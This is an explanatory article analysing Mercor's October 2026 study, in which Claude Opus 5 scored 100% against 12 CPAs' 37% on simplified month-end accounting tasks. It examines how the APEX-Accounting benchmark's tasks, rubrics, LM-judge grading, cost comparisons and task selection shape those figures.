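# Mercor's October 2026 study comparing AI models with certified public accountants

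## What did Mercor test, and who is Mercor?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. On 1 October 2026 it published a comparison of 12 certified public accountants (CPAs) with several AI models. Both groups worked through the same four exercises in closing a company's monthly accounts (Barton, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, 2026). The accountants met about 37% of the grading criteria on average. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, met all of them in each of its 20 attempts.

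How much those percentages mean depends on what the work was and on how Mercor turned a set of accounts into a score.

### The month-end close

A company keeps a ledger, a running record of what it earns, spends, owns and owes. At the end of each month, in a process called the month-end close, its accountants check the ledger against outside evidence such as bank statements, add missing entries, correct errors and finalize the month's figures so that managers and lenders can rely on them.

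Much of the difficulty is timing. Under US accounting rules, a company records a cost in the month it receives the goods or service, regardless of when the bill arrives. Suppose a law firm does $4,000 of work for a company in December and sends its bill on 10 January. On 31 December the ledger shows nothing because there is no invoice. The accountant has to learn about the work from another source, such as an email, a contract or a note from the legal department, and then record an accrual, which is a $4,000 expense in December and a matching $4,000 debt to the law firm. When the bill arrives in January, the accountant sets it against that debt. December's profit will be $4,000 too high if the accountant misses the accrual, and the cost will be counted twice if the accountant makes the accrual but then enters the January bill as a new expense.

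The study's exercises are simplified versions of tasks from APEX-Accounting, a larger test that Mercor published in July 2026 with Ramp, a finance software company. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, sort the work of the close into four kinds:

- Reconciliation means tying two records together, such as the ledger's cash balance and the bank's, and explaining or correcting any difference.
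- Data entry is the posting of transactions, bills and invoices.
- Variance analysis compares the month's figures with the budget or with earlier months and explains what moved them.
- Schedules and accruals cover the legal bill above, along with supporting tables such as one that spreads a year's insurance premium over twelve months.

The pieces depend on one another. For example, an accountant who misses the legal bill will probably find that December's legal costs look oddly low against the budget, but may not work out why.

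According to MIT Sloan's summary of research by the accounting researchers Choi and Xie, firms using AI accounting software finish their monthly statements just over two weeks after month-end, and other firms take over a week longer. An exercise that one person can finish in an afternoon covers only a small part of a real monthly close. Mercor's *AI in accounting*, an overview of the field, rates the close as medium-risk work to hand to AI and recommends that a person review all of it before sign-off.

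### What a CPA licence covers

A CPA is an accountant licensed by a US state after exams and supervised experience. Each state writes its own rules, using a model law from two national bodies as a template. Liger-Burton (2025), in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*, lists three routes in the current version of that law, all of which require passing the CPA Exam. The first two require one year of professional experience and either a graduate degree in accounting or a bachelor's degree plus 30 credit hours, roughly an extra year of university. The third, added in 2025, requires a bachelor's degree and two years of experience, without the extra credits. States have adopted it quickly. In spring 2026, CFO Brew counted 38 states that had introduced new pathways since 2025, and by late June Hagy (2026), in *States overhaul 150-hour rule*, found only a few that had yet to make changes.

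The 12 participants were well above these minimums. They averaged about five and a half years of accounting experience, although the full title of Barton's post calls them "junior accountants".

A CPA licence mainly gives its holder the right to sign an audit opinion, the formal statement that a company's accounts fairly present its finances. State laws reserve that right for CPAs because banks and investors rely on these opinions when they lend and invest. But most bookkeeping needs no licence, and many of the people who close a company's books each month don't have one. Benchek and colleagues describe the tasks in their benchmark as the work that fills most of a bookkeeper's or staff accountant's job, and they left out tax and audit.

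So the study gave CPAs work that the law does not reserve for them. Their licences are good evidence that they know the accounting rules and have worked in the field, but weaker evidence that they have practised this particular job, since a CPA can spend years in audit or tax and seldom close a set of books.

The licensing exam would not have been a useful comparison either. Benchek and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 85.1% across the CPA Exam and three other professional exams when its prompt included ten worked examples. Exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, but an accountant at month-end first has to find the facts in files that may contradict each other. Mercor and Ramp set out to test this part of the work.

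### How a set of accounts becomes a percentage

APEX-Accounting is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets people compare models. It has 160 tasks across 10 simulated companies. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks are valuable as "proxies for real-world performance", so a high score is meaningful only to the extent that the tasks resemble the work people care about.

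The accountants who wrote the tasks also wrote a rubric for each one, so that scores would depend less on the grader's judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria, which are statements about the answer that each get a pass or a fail. One of the public sample tasks concerns a law firm's books. One criterion in its rubric requires the answer to state that a certain group of attorney charges totals $23,500.00, and another requires it to identify those charges as recorded incorrectly. Only the final answer counts, and every criterion carries the same weight, so an answer that meets 11 of 24 criteria scores 45.8%.

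The accountants' 37% is an average of this sort. It includes credit for partly correct work, so it is not the share of exercises they got entirely right.

A language model on its own only produces text, so to do this kind of work it has to run as an agent, with software around it, called a harness, that supplies tools. The model reads the task and requests a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model sends a message without a tool request, which the harness treats as the final answer. Benchek and colleagues published extracts from a run on the law-firm task by Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. It listed the files, read through a ledger workbook tab by tab, searched the general ledger, wrote a short program to scan for bills it might have missed, and answered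 on its 19th turn after using tools 41 times. It scored the 45.8% mentioned above.

The rubric doesn't show whether 45.8% is a good score. Its top mark corresponds to an answer that experts prepared to the highest professional standard, and working accountants might come close to that standard or fall far short of it. When Mercor launched the benchmark, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4%. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, took this to mean that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would". That follows if a professional would score about 100%, but the post reported no scores for professionals. A score of 56.4% would be poor if accountants typically scored 95%, but better than theirs if they typically scored 40%.

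The missing number is a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes collecting one by giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tool access as the AI system. For general abilities, it proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most adults would not know what an accrual is, so a researcher testing accounting has to choose a group of professionals instead. A trainee, a CPA with five years' experience and a veteran finance director would presumably set quite different baselines, so a model could score above the trainee's baseline but below the director's.

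Most benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, 146 papers presented one and 305 did not. Cost is probably a large part of the reason, since professionals charge for their time and running a model is cheap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers who have a human baseline to give its statistical uncertainty and report any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without one should offer another comparison, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

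Barton gives a broader reason for paying accountants to take the test. Benchmark scores have risen sharply over the last few years, but AI has added little or nothing to measured US productivity growth. One possible explanation is that benchmarks reflect real work less well than they seem to, which is hard to judge without seeing how people do on the same tasks. In the October study, the accountants scored 37% on four simplified exercises, which cannot be compared with Claude Fable 5's 56.4% on the full benchmark of 160 tasks.

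### Mercor's business

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023 as an AI recruiting tool and later shifted its focus to training data. Recruiting is still a large part of its work. According to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, an AI system interviews applicants with questions adapted to their field, and Mercor's staff review the result. The company advertised contract work at $10 to $150 an hour, and said that the average was $86 and that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. It also says its network includes more than five million experts, far more than work on its projects in any given year.

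These contractors write tasks and rubrics and grade the work of AI models. An AI laboratory can keep a task and its rubric out of training and use them as a test, as Mercor does with APEX-Accounting, or it can train a model on them. In training, the model attempts the task many times, each attempt is scored against the rubric, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent also needs software to practise on. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds replicas of workplace software such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack for this purpose, as Lazarus reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026).

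Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report.

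Mercor has grown very fast, and it kept growing after a serious security failure in March 2026. Hackers took an estimated four terabytes of its data, including contractors' Social Security numbers and passport scans, and internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier laboratory had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach. But according to 茄子's summary later that month, Meta's work with the company was still on hold.

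On 10 November 2026, about six weeks after the accounting study came out, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its October 2025 valuation. The sum includes a purchase of shares from employees, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, noted that the company had not said how much went to employees and how much was new capital. Nvidia, one of the investors, is also a customer. *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*, in The Information, describes Mercor as helping Nvidia develop its open models.

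Mercor wants its next stage of growth to come from ordinary companies. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes the product as a custom evaluation that Mercor and a client build from the client's workflows to show how well AI models handle them and where more training might help. According to Riley, Hiremath argues for buying one because a high score on a published test does not guarantee that a model can handle a particular business's software, rules and unusual cases. Mercor expects AI laboratories to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

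Accounting is an obvious place to look for such clients, since every company has books to close, and the study also serves as an advertisement for this kind of testing. Mercor's customers already include Anthropic, which made the model with the perfect score, and Ramp, which helped build the benchmark and is listed as a client in Mercor's fundraising material.

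## What did the study do, and what did it find?

Barton reports that on "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks", frontier models (the most capable ones available) are now faster and more accurate than junior accountants, including the best one in the study. Mercor thought the result was so provocative that it considered not publishing it, because it feared people would misread it.

### The four scenarios

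In each of the four scenarios, the accountants had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and hand in a table of results. The scenarios covered a nonprofit's budget allocation, a hotel's revenue and commissions, an analysis of event revenue, and a lease schedule, according to the Korean news report *회계사 12명 모집해 AI와 대결해보게 했더니... 결과가 꽤나 충격적이다* (채, 2026).

These are ordinary accounting jobs, though the study's tasks may have depended on different details from these textbook examples. A nonprofit often receives grants that it may spend only on certain programs, so its accountant has to divide shared costs such as rent between programs, perhaps by floor space or staff hours. When a travel website keeps its commission on a hotel booking and passes on the rest, the hotel receives less than the guest paid, but its accountant usually has to record the full price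 as revenue and the commission as a cost. A company that runs events collects deposits months ahead, and each deposit counts as a debt to the customer until the event takes place.

The lease schedule involves the most arithmetic. Under US rules, a company records most leases longer than a year as a debt equal to the present value of the remaining rent. For a three-year lease at $10,000 a year, with rent due at the end of each year and an interest rate of 6%, the debt starts at about $26,730. Over the first year, interest adds $1,604 and the rent payment subtracts $10,000, leaving $18,334. The schedule repeats this calculation each year until the balance reaches zero. If the accountant overlooks a clause that raises the rent in the third year, the opening debt and the balances at the end of the first and second years will all be wrong.

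### Time limits, pay and tools

Barton's post is a short summary of a longer paper. In the post, Barton does not say how long the accountants had, what Mercor paid them, which tools they could use or how Mercor simplified the tasks, all of which affect what the scores mean.

If Mercor set a limit of three hours, for example, some accountants may have handed in unfinished tables, and their low scores would partly reflect slow work rather than mistakes. Pay also affects how carefully people check their answers. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly and an hourly rate rewards taking longer, but neither rewards accuracy without a bonus for it.

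Benchek and colleagues gave each simulated company in the full benchmark an accounting system, along with spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. It would be useful to know whether the 12 accountants also had a working accounting system or only a folder of exported files, and whether they could look up accounting rules online.

The same question came up in medicine with a study Microsoft published in June 2025, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnosis exercises. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 British and American doctors with 5 to 20 years of experience averaged 20%. But the doctors could not use textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In a hospital, a doctor with one of these cases would look things up and ask a specialist, so the 20% is a poor estimate of how often such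 patients get the right diagnosis.

The hardest omission to work around is how Mercor simplified the tasks. Kern and colleagues write that closing the books requires an agent to reconcile conflicting files, apply company-specific context, carry its conclusions through several steps and get the right result consistently. Mercor could have made the tasks easier by removing some of the conflicting files, stating a rule that the original left for the accountant to find, or cutting the number of steps, and each choice would produce a different test. Mercor probably simplified them a good deal, since recent frontier models score at or near 100% on the study tasks, whereas the highest score on the full benchmark's leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%.

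### The abandoned measurement of uplift

Mercor originally designed the study to find out how much using AI improves accountants' work, which researchers call uplift. The standard way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to do the tasks either alone or with an AI model, then compare the two groups.

Suppose accountants score 37% alone, a model scores 60% alone, and accountants using the model score 75%. Using the model raises the accountants' score by 38 points. They also score 15 points higher than the model does alone, so they must be contributing something, perhaps by catching some of the model's mistakes. A firm deciding how to divide work between its staff and software would want to know both differences.

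Claude Opus 5 scored 100% by itself, so accountants using it could not have scored higher. They could have matched it by giving Claude the task and copying out the table, or done worse by overruling a correct answer.

Barton's conclusion that there was "no room to measure uplift" is a little too strong. The accountants' score could have risen from 37% to 100%, although that gain would have shown only that accountants can pass on an answer. Mercor could also have measured time, since an accountant who doesn't know that Claude's table is perfect has good reason to check it, and an employer would want to know how long that takes.

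Mercor could have measured what accountants add to a model's accuracy only on tasks that the model gets partly wrong. The full benchmark had some, but accountants who averaged 37% on the simplified versions would presumably have done very badly on the originals, and each attempt would have taken longer and cost more. There may not be many tasks left in this kind of accounting that a model fails but a person can feasibly do in an afternoon.

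Another, much larger planned experiment addresses the question that Mercor dropped. *Human + AI in Accounting*, a study listed in a public registry of social science trials, would recruit about 300 accountants for jobs such as categorizing transactions and reconciling accounts. All of them would use accounting software, but only the treatment group would have AI assistance. The researchers also have records from a partner company, but the accounting firms in those records chose whether to use AI. If well-run firms adopt AI sooner, their better results may come from good management rather than the software. Having the researchers decide who gets AI avoids much of this problem. The study would cover productivity, errors, and how people interact with the AI.

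Barton writes that the post focuses on unassisted people, and the post's chart describes the human group as "accountants without AI". Neither makes clear whether Mercor also had accountants do some of the work with AI before it changed its plans.

### Accuracy and time

The accountants averaged about 37%, a little above the 30% that the task authors had expected of a junior accountant. Results ranged from 0% to about 90%.

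This range more likely describes single attempts. 채 reads it as the spread between people, with the weakest accountant scoring 0% overall and the best about 90%. But the description of Barton's chart gives the range for accuracy on the four tasks, then the time most attempts took, and it also counts Claude's results by attempt. A licensed CPA is also unlikely to have failed every criterion in four separate scenarios, but could easily have gotten one table badly wrong or left it unfinished.

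If the range describes individual attempts, no accountant got everything right even once, and their best table was worse than all 20 of Claude's. The best accountant's average could then be well below 90%, since the top score may have been one good attempt among several poor ones. If the range describes each accountant's average instead, the best accountant averaged about 90% and may have had a perfect score or two. Claude did better than the accountants on either reading, but by much less on the second.

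Barton does not give the number of human attempts. If twelve people each did four scenarios, they made 48 attempts, or fewer if they did some with AI. Claude's 20 attempts would come to five per scenario if Mercor divided them evenly. Repeating the tasks checks consistency, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Claude was consistent, but 20 attempts at only four scenarios are weak evidence of how it would handle others.

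Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude finished each of its attempts in under 10 minutes, so it was more than three times as fast as an accountant who took 30 minutes and more than 18 times as fast as one who took three hours. 채 gives three hours as the maximum, but Barton's figure covers only most of the attempts, so a few may have taken longer.

The gap would probably be smaller in a real close, where much of the time is spent waiting, for instance for a supplier to send a missing statement or a manager to explain a payment. A model has to wait for these just as an accountant does. In the study, the models and the accountants had the files from the start.

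### Cost

Mercor compared the cost per criterion met. An accountant cost $10.35 per criterion and Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21, which makes the accountant 49 times as expensive. Elsewhere Barton describes frontier models as "more than an order of magnitude cheaper", and the phrase in the page's description, written for search engines and link previews, is "10x cheaper". Barton doesn't explain the lower figure, which may just be a loose version of "an order of magnitude".

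The accountants' cost per criterion met is high because their time is expensive and they got most of the criteria wrong. For example, an accountant paid $40 for an hour's work on a task with ten criteria would cost $4 per criterion if the answer met all ten, but $10 if it met only four. The accountants' low scores therefore hurt them in both the accuracy and the cost figures.

Multiplying $10.35 by 37% removes the second effect and gives about $3.83 per criterion attempted, whether or not the accountant met it. Claude met every criterion, so its figure stays at $0.21, and the accountant is about 18 times as expensive on this measure. The $3.83 and the ratio are approximate because the 37% is rounded, and because an average of scores differs slightly from the share of all criteria met if some scenarios had more criteria than others.

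Either ratio is defensible. A company that pays for a table and finds most of it wrong has got less than 37% of what it wanted, because somebody will have to redo much of the work. That favors the ratio of 49, which may even understate how much more the accountants' work costs than Claude's. But their low score may be largely due to the test conditions, and if they would do much better in their own jobs, 18 is the better guide to how the cost of their work compares with Claude's.

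If the simplified scenarios had about as many criteria as the full benchmark's tasks, an accountant cost roughly $57 per scenario and Claude roughly $3. Mercor's leaderboard page for the full benchmark lists 1,475 criteria over 100 tasks (the July paper had 160 tasks), or about 15 per task. Mercor based the human cost on the median US accountant's wage. At that wage, about $40 an hour, $57 pays for a little under an hour and a half of work, which is consistent with the 30 to 180 minutes that most attempts took.

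Claude's $0.21 does not appear to include any human checking. Barton doesn't break the figure down, but such a small amount can hardly cover more than the charge for running the model. At $40 an hour, $3 buys less than five minutes of an accountant's time. In practice someone would review the table before it went into the accounts, and even a short review would cost more than running the model. The table below adds half an hour of review per scenario. Apart from the first row, all its figures are estimates based on the 37% average, and the last two also assume 15 criteria per scenario and a wage of $40 an hour.

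| Cost per criterion | Accountant | Claude Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, as Barton reports it | $10.35 | $0.21 | 49 |
| Criteria attempted | $3.83 | $0.21 | 18 |
| Criteria attempted, with a review of Claude's work only | $3.83 | $1.54 | 2.5 |
| Criteria attempted, with a review of both | $5.16 | $1.54 | 3.3 |

The half hour for review is a guess, and the ratio depends heavily on it. With a ten-minute review of Claude's work alone, the accountant would cost about six times as much. A reviewer who had to trace every number back to the files might take nearly as long as the accountant did, and most of the saving would disappear. The last two rows also leave out the cost of fixing any errors the reviewer finds. Based on these scores, that cost would be large for the accountants' tables and zero for Claude's.

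The wage used probably understates what the accountants cost. It leaves out payroll taxes, health insurance, office space and an employer's other costs, and it may be lower than what Mercor pays. In one advert, Mercor offered CPAs $60 to $80 an hour for contract work on environments for training and testing AI models. That job was different from taking part in the study, but at $70 an hour the accountants' cost per criterion met would rise to about $18, and the ratio would rise from 49 to about 86.

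### Scores by model release

Mercor also ran older and cheaper models on the study tasks, and Barton plots their scores by release date. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored near 0%. OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, scored above the accountants' average. GPT-5, released that August, scored about 69%. Claude Opus 5 and other recent frontier models scored at or near 100%.

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is probably due in part to how the models answer. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length and use tools before answering, while GPT-4o answers more or less directly. The study's tasks require a long search through files followed by several linked calculations, so a model that tries to answer straight away is likely to go wrong early.

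The dates on the chart are the models' release dates. Mercor published the benchmark in July 2026, so it almost certainly ran GPT-4o and o3 on these tasks long after they came out, and probably with a recent harness. An accounting firm that tried o3 in spring 2025 would have had to set up its own agent with the software available then, and might well have got poorer results. Barton's claim that the best models still fell short of the average accountant "eighteen months ago" therefore describes what the models were capable of, which may have been more than firms were getting from them.

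Models also took longer to surpass the best human work than the average. GPT-5 scored 69%, well above the accountants' average of 37% but below the top of their range, about 90%.

Barton expects large productivity gains in accounting even if models stop improving, and larger ones if the trend in the chart continues. The top score on these four scenarios can't rise any further because several models already get 100%, so the test can't show which of those models is best. Further progress would have to show up on harder tasks, or in lower prices and shorter times on these ones.

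Some current models still score below the average accountant on the study's tasks. Barton's chart shows several budget and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) below the 37% line, including Qwen3.5-122B from the Chinese company Alibaba. A small accounting firm might choose a model like this because it is cheap, or because the firm can run it on its own computers and keep clients' records in-house.

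## How were the accounting tasks built and graded?

The four scenarios in the October study are simplified versions of tasks that Mercor designed to be hard for AI models. Benchek and colleagues explain how they built and graded the original tasks, which gives a good idea of the kind of test the accountants took.

### The simulated companies

Mercor recruited 42 accounting experts to create the benchmark. They had a median of 11 years' experience, about twice the average for participants in the October study. Twenty-two of them had worked at a Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC).

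Benchek and colleagues built 10 simulated companies, called worlds. Each world is a collection of files showing a company at the end of a particular month, with its own accounts, sources of revenue and balances from earlier periods. A world's tasks draw on about 73 different files on average. Ramp helped choose a mix of industries, sizes and locations. The mistakes they describe involve hotel room-nights and a donor's restricted gift, so the companies probably include a hotel and a nonprofit, like two of the October scenarios.

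Before producing a company's files, the team wrote a specification that described every file and task. It included a "trap register", a list of all the contradictions they intended to plant. For example, a contract might set a monthly fee of $2,000 while the supplier's invoices charge $2,200. The register let the team tell a deliberate contradiction from a mistake in their own data.

Benchek and colleagues report that most of these companies' files were "synthetically populated", with experts specifying and reviewing the contents, so software probably generated many of the individual entries. Kern and colleagues are less precise in the launch post, where they say accountants wrote every transaction and discrepancy.

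Invented files have a big advantage in a test of AI models, which may have seen real company documents in training. The team also screened the files against public sources. The disadvantage is that somebody deliberately included each contradiction, and the files contain the evidence to resolve it. In a real company, some differences come from old typing errors that nobody can trace.

To remove accidental errors, three to five experts tried a handful of tasks in each world, looking for missing data and unplanned contradictions. Other experts later solved 20 of the tasks from scratch as a final check.

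### The four kinds of task

Each world has 16 tasks, for 160 in all. A task consists of a request, the files needed to answer it, an expert's reference answer and a rubric. The request describes the output but usually doesn't name the files or explain methods that a competent accountant would know. On average, the person or model has to find and read 7.5 files per task.

For each kind of task, the table gives the number of tasks, the average rubric length and a simple illustrative example. The benchmark's actual tasks usually take many more steps.

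| Kind of task | Tasks | Average criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 14.6 | The ledger shows $52,300 in the bank, but the bank statement shows $54,100. The difference is a check for $1,800 that a supplier has not cashed. |
| Data entry | 26 | 16.4 | A software bill for $1,200 arrives, and the accountant records it under the right supplier, account and month. |
| Variance analysis | 28 | 14.5 | Travel cost $14,000 against a budget of $8,000 because a conference took place a month early. |
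| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 10.3 | A company paid $12,000 for a year's insurance from 1 October. On 31 December, $9,000 of that still covers future months. |

The experts had to limit each criterion to a single fact or judgment, so that an answer that got one fact wrong could still earn credit for another. They also had to make each criterion gradable on its own and could not require anything beyond the request. Where rounding could produce slightly different answers, the criterion accepts a range.

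These rules make grading more consistent, but a response that uses the wrong starting figure and does everything else correctly still fails every APEX-Accounting criterion that depends on that figure. A teacher might give a student marks for the method in the same situation.

### The law firm's $23,500

Mercor keeps the 160 tasks private, but it has released 10 tasks from an eleventh world. This world is a fictional Philadelphia law firm called Sterling, Marsh & Associates that is closing its books for December 2024. Its 90 files include bank statements, payroll records, a general ledger and a folder of 21 invoices from contract attorneys (lawyers hired for particular pieces of work).

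One task concerns client cost advances. Law firms often pay costs for a client's case, such as a court filing fee, and collect the money later. Payments to outsiders for a particular case are usually called hard costs, while services the firm provides itself, such as photocopying, are called soft costs.

The distinction matters because the firm capitalizes costs it expects the client to repay, recording them as assets, and expenses costs it treats as its own, subtracting them from profit straight away. If the firm pays a $400 filing fee and capitalizes it, its cash falls by $400, but it gains a $400 claim on the client, so its profit doesn't change. If it expenses the fee, its profit falls by $400.

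The task is to compare the firm's separate record of client cost advances with the matching general ledger account, check that the firm capitalized hard costs and expensed soft costs, and identify anything that needs correcting.

The balances are easy to compare, since both are $0.00. But the firm had expensed $23,500 it paid contract attorneys for work on a case called Whitfield, when it should have capitalized the cost. The payment was missing from both balances, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Finding it required looking through the expense accounts for costs that didn't belong there.

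Even then, the bills alone would not have shown that the fees should be capitalized, because a law firm's payments to a contract attorney are often an ordinary labor expense. The evidence was in a document called the cost-recovery addendum, which is presumably an addition to the client's agreement that lets the firm recover the fees. An accountant who read the bills but missed the addendum would have had a fairly good reason to leave the $23,500 where it was.

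Muse Spark 1.1, the Meta model whose run Benchek and colleagues published, made roughly this mistake. It first read a workbook that set out the firm's rules for hard and soft costs. It then opened the list of closing balances and a summary of the Whitfield settlement, looked at what was in the folder of contract attorney invoices, and searched the general ledger for entries on the Whitfield case.

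By the thirteenth turn, the model had found the relevant bills and named three of the suppliers in its notes. It then wrote a program to check whether the firm had wrongly expensed costs in two other cases, Meadowbrook and Ferndale. This was the right kind of error to look for, but the model had already passed over the Whitfield bills, and it never opened the cost-recovery addendum.

Its final answer reported that the two balances agreed at $0.00 and that several related figures matched, including the $45,000 settlement. It found one mistake, which was that the firm had labeled three hard-cost transactions totaling $2,950 as soft costs. It recommended changing the labels and leaving the general ledger as it was.

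That answer met 11 of the 24 criteria. Muse Spark got credit for matching the balances, checking the supporting figures and catching the wrong labels. It failed the two criteria that required identifying the Whitfield fees as an error and giving their total. Many of the other 11 criteria it failed probably concerned the same error, since the experts built the task around it.

Benchek and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to an incomplete search for information. They also found that the model made a reasoning error by taking the zero balance as evidence that there was nothing to capitalize.

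A score of 45.8% is generous if the aim is to get the books right, because a manager who followed Muse Spark's advice would have fixed three labels but closed the year with the $23,500 still in the wrong place.

The grading is strict in other ways. Mercor's leaderboard page shows how an unnamed model's answer was marked on three of this task's criteria. The answer passed two criteria for reporting each balance as $0.00, but failed a third that required the difference between them, also $0.00, presumably because it didn't state the difference.

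### The model that grades the answers

An LM judge, which is a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Mercor uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each criterion, the judge receives the request, the criterion and the final answer, and returns "Met" or "Not Met" with a short explanation. It isn't given the steps that led to the answer, so a lucky guess can pass, but it penalizes answers that hedge by offering several possibilities.

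To test how well this works, Benchek and colleagues took 40 runs each from Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 120 runs had 1,687 criteria in total. Three experts independently labeled every criterion as met or not met, and the team took the majority's label as correct.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 799 | 21 |
| Experts: not met | 28 | 839 |

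The judge matched the experts' majority vote on 1,638 criteria, or 97.1%. The experts were unanimous on 1,505 criteria and split two to one on the other 182, so on average each expert matched the majority about 96.4% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one of the experts, even though each expert's own vote counted toward the majority.

The judge's mistakes also largely cancel out in an average. The experts passed 820 criteria and the judge passed 827, so the average score over all the criteria would be 48.6% with the experts' labels and 49.0% with the judge's.

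The judge agreed with the experts 94.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, compared with 98% or more for the other two models. The experts had marked as failed about 8% of the criteria that the judge passed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge made fewer mistakes in the other direction, so GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark score may be two or three points too high.

Benchek and colleagues compared 10 possible judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well as the best of the expensive ones, and it wasn't on the leaderboard, so it wouldn't be grading its own answers. All 10 used a grading prompt that the team had improved with GEPA, which automatically rewrites a prompt over and over and keeps the best versions. If the team used some of the same 1,687 labels to improve the prompt, the 97.1% would be slightly too high.

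### Who graded the accountants?

In the October post, Barton does not say whether the same judge graded the accountants. Their tables must have been checked against a rubric, because the cost comparison counts rubric criteria, but the grader could have been DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another model or a person.

If it was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the July check is only partly reassuring, because AI models wrote every answer in that check and people may write theirs differently. An accountant short of time might leave out a subtotal that any colleague could work out, and lose the mark as the law-firm answer did. Asking for a table of results should reduce this problem, since a table has a place for each figure.

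Ordinary grading errors can't explain much of the gap between 37% and 100%. A judge that was wrong about 3% of the time would usually change an average score by three points at most. Grading errors could explain most of the gap only if the judge rejected correct human answers far more often than the July check suggests.

Claude Opus 5's perfect record suggests that grading was, if anything, more accurate on the study tasks than in the July check, when the judge wrongly failed about 2.6% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If each scenario had about 15 criteria, the same error rate would have produced about eight wrong fails among the 300 criteria in Claude's 20 attempts, but there were none. A short table of numbers may be easier to grade than a long written answer, or people may have checked the grades. Grading errors also tend to cluster on badly worded criteria, and these four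 scenarios may have had few of those.

### Choosing the hardest tasks

The experts originally wrote 599 tasks. Frontier models scored consistently high on them, which made it hard to compare the models, so Mercor kept only the hardest material.

Benchek and colleagues first removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. They had too few of these to test the skill properly, and a person would have had to answer the model's questions. They acknowledge that this leaves out something staff accountants do constantly.

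Mercor then used three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, to measure difficulty. For each company with at least 16 approved tasks, it averaged the models' scores on the 16 hardest. The 10 companies with the lowest averages became the benchmark. The law firm, which is the public sample, had the next lowest average, so the $23,500 error comes from the easiest of the 11 companies Mercor kept.

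The 160 tasks are a little over a quarter of the original pool, and Mercor chose them because models did badly on them. A score on the benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how much of an ordinary month-end close a model can do. Kern and colleagues wrote in July that the best models completed just over half of a professional's work, but that figure covers only the hardest part of the work their experts had devised. Models were already doing well on the full pool, according to the benchmark's own description.

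Selecting tasks this way could also be unfair to some developers. If a task was included because Claude Opus 4.8 has a particular weakness, other Anthropic models may share that weakness and score lower than they would have on a neutral set. Benchek and colleagues raise this problem but doubt that it determined the rankings, since newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI came first and third. That is a reasonable argument about the order, but the selection could still have affected the gaps between scores. Claude Fable 5 might have led Meta's Muse Spark by more on a neutral set, since none of the three filtering models came from Meta.

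Mercor has since cut the benchmark to 100 tasks, and its leaderboard now averages four runs per task, up from three in July. *APEX Benchmarks*, Mercor's overview of its current tests, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the top model with a score of 71.5%, compared with July's 56.4%. Newer models probably explain most of the rise, though some of it could come from the change in tasks.

Mercor's task selection should have favored the accountants in the October study, because it filtered out much of the work that AI already did well without also filtering out work that people did well. This makes Claude's perfect score more impressive, but how much more depends on how well the simplified scenarios preserved the difficulties that caused the earlier models to fail. Claude Opus 5 is also newer than all three models used for the filtering, so it may not have shared the weaknesses that the filter selected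 for.

The advantage to the accountants may have been small, because a contradiction buried in the seventh file is hard for both models and people to find.

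## Why did licensed accountants score so low?

Accountants with a licence and five and a half years' experience should be able to split a budget or build a lease schedule, but those in the study averaged 37%. According to Barton, they scored low because the tasks started out as attempts to make AI models fail, one overlooked number could ruin most of an answer, and the participants worked alone on the books of a company they had never seen. One of the task writers called the traps in the tasks realistic, but said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

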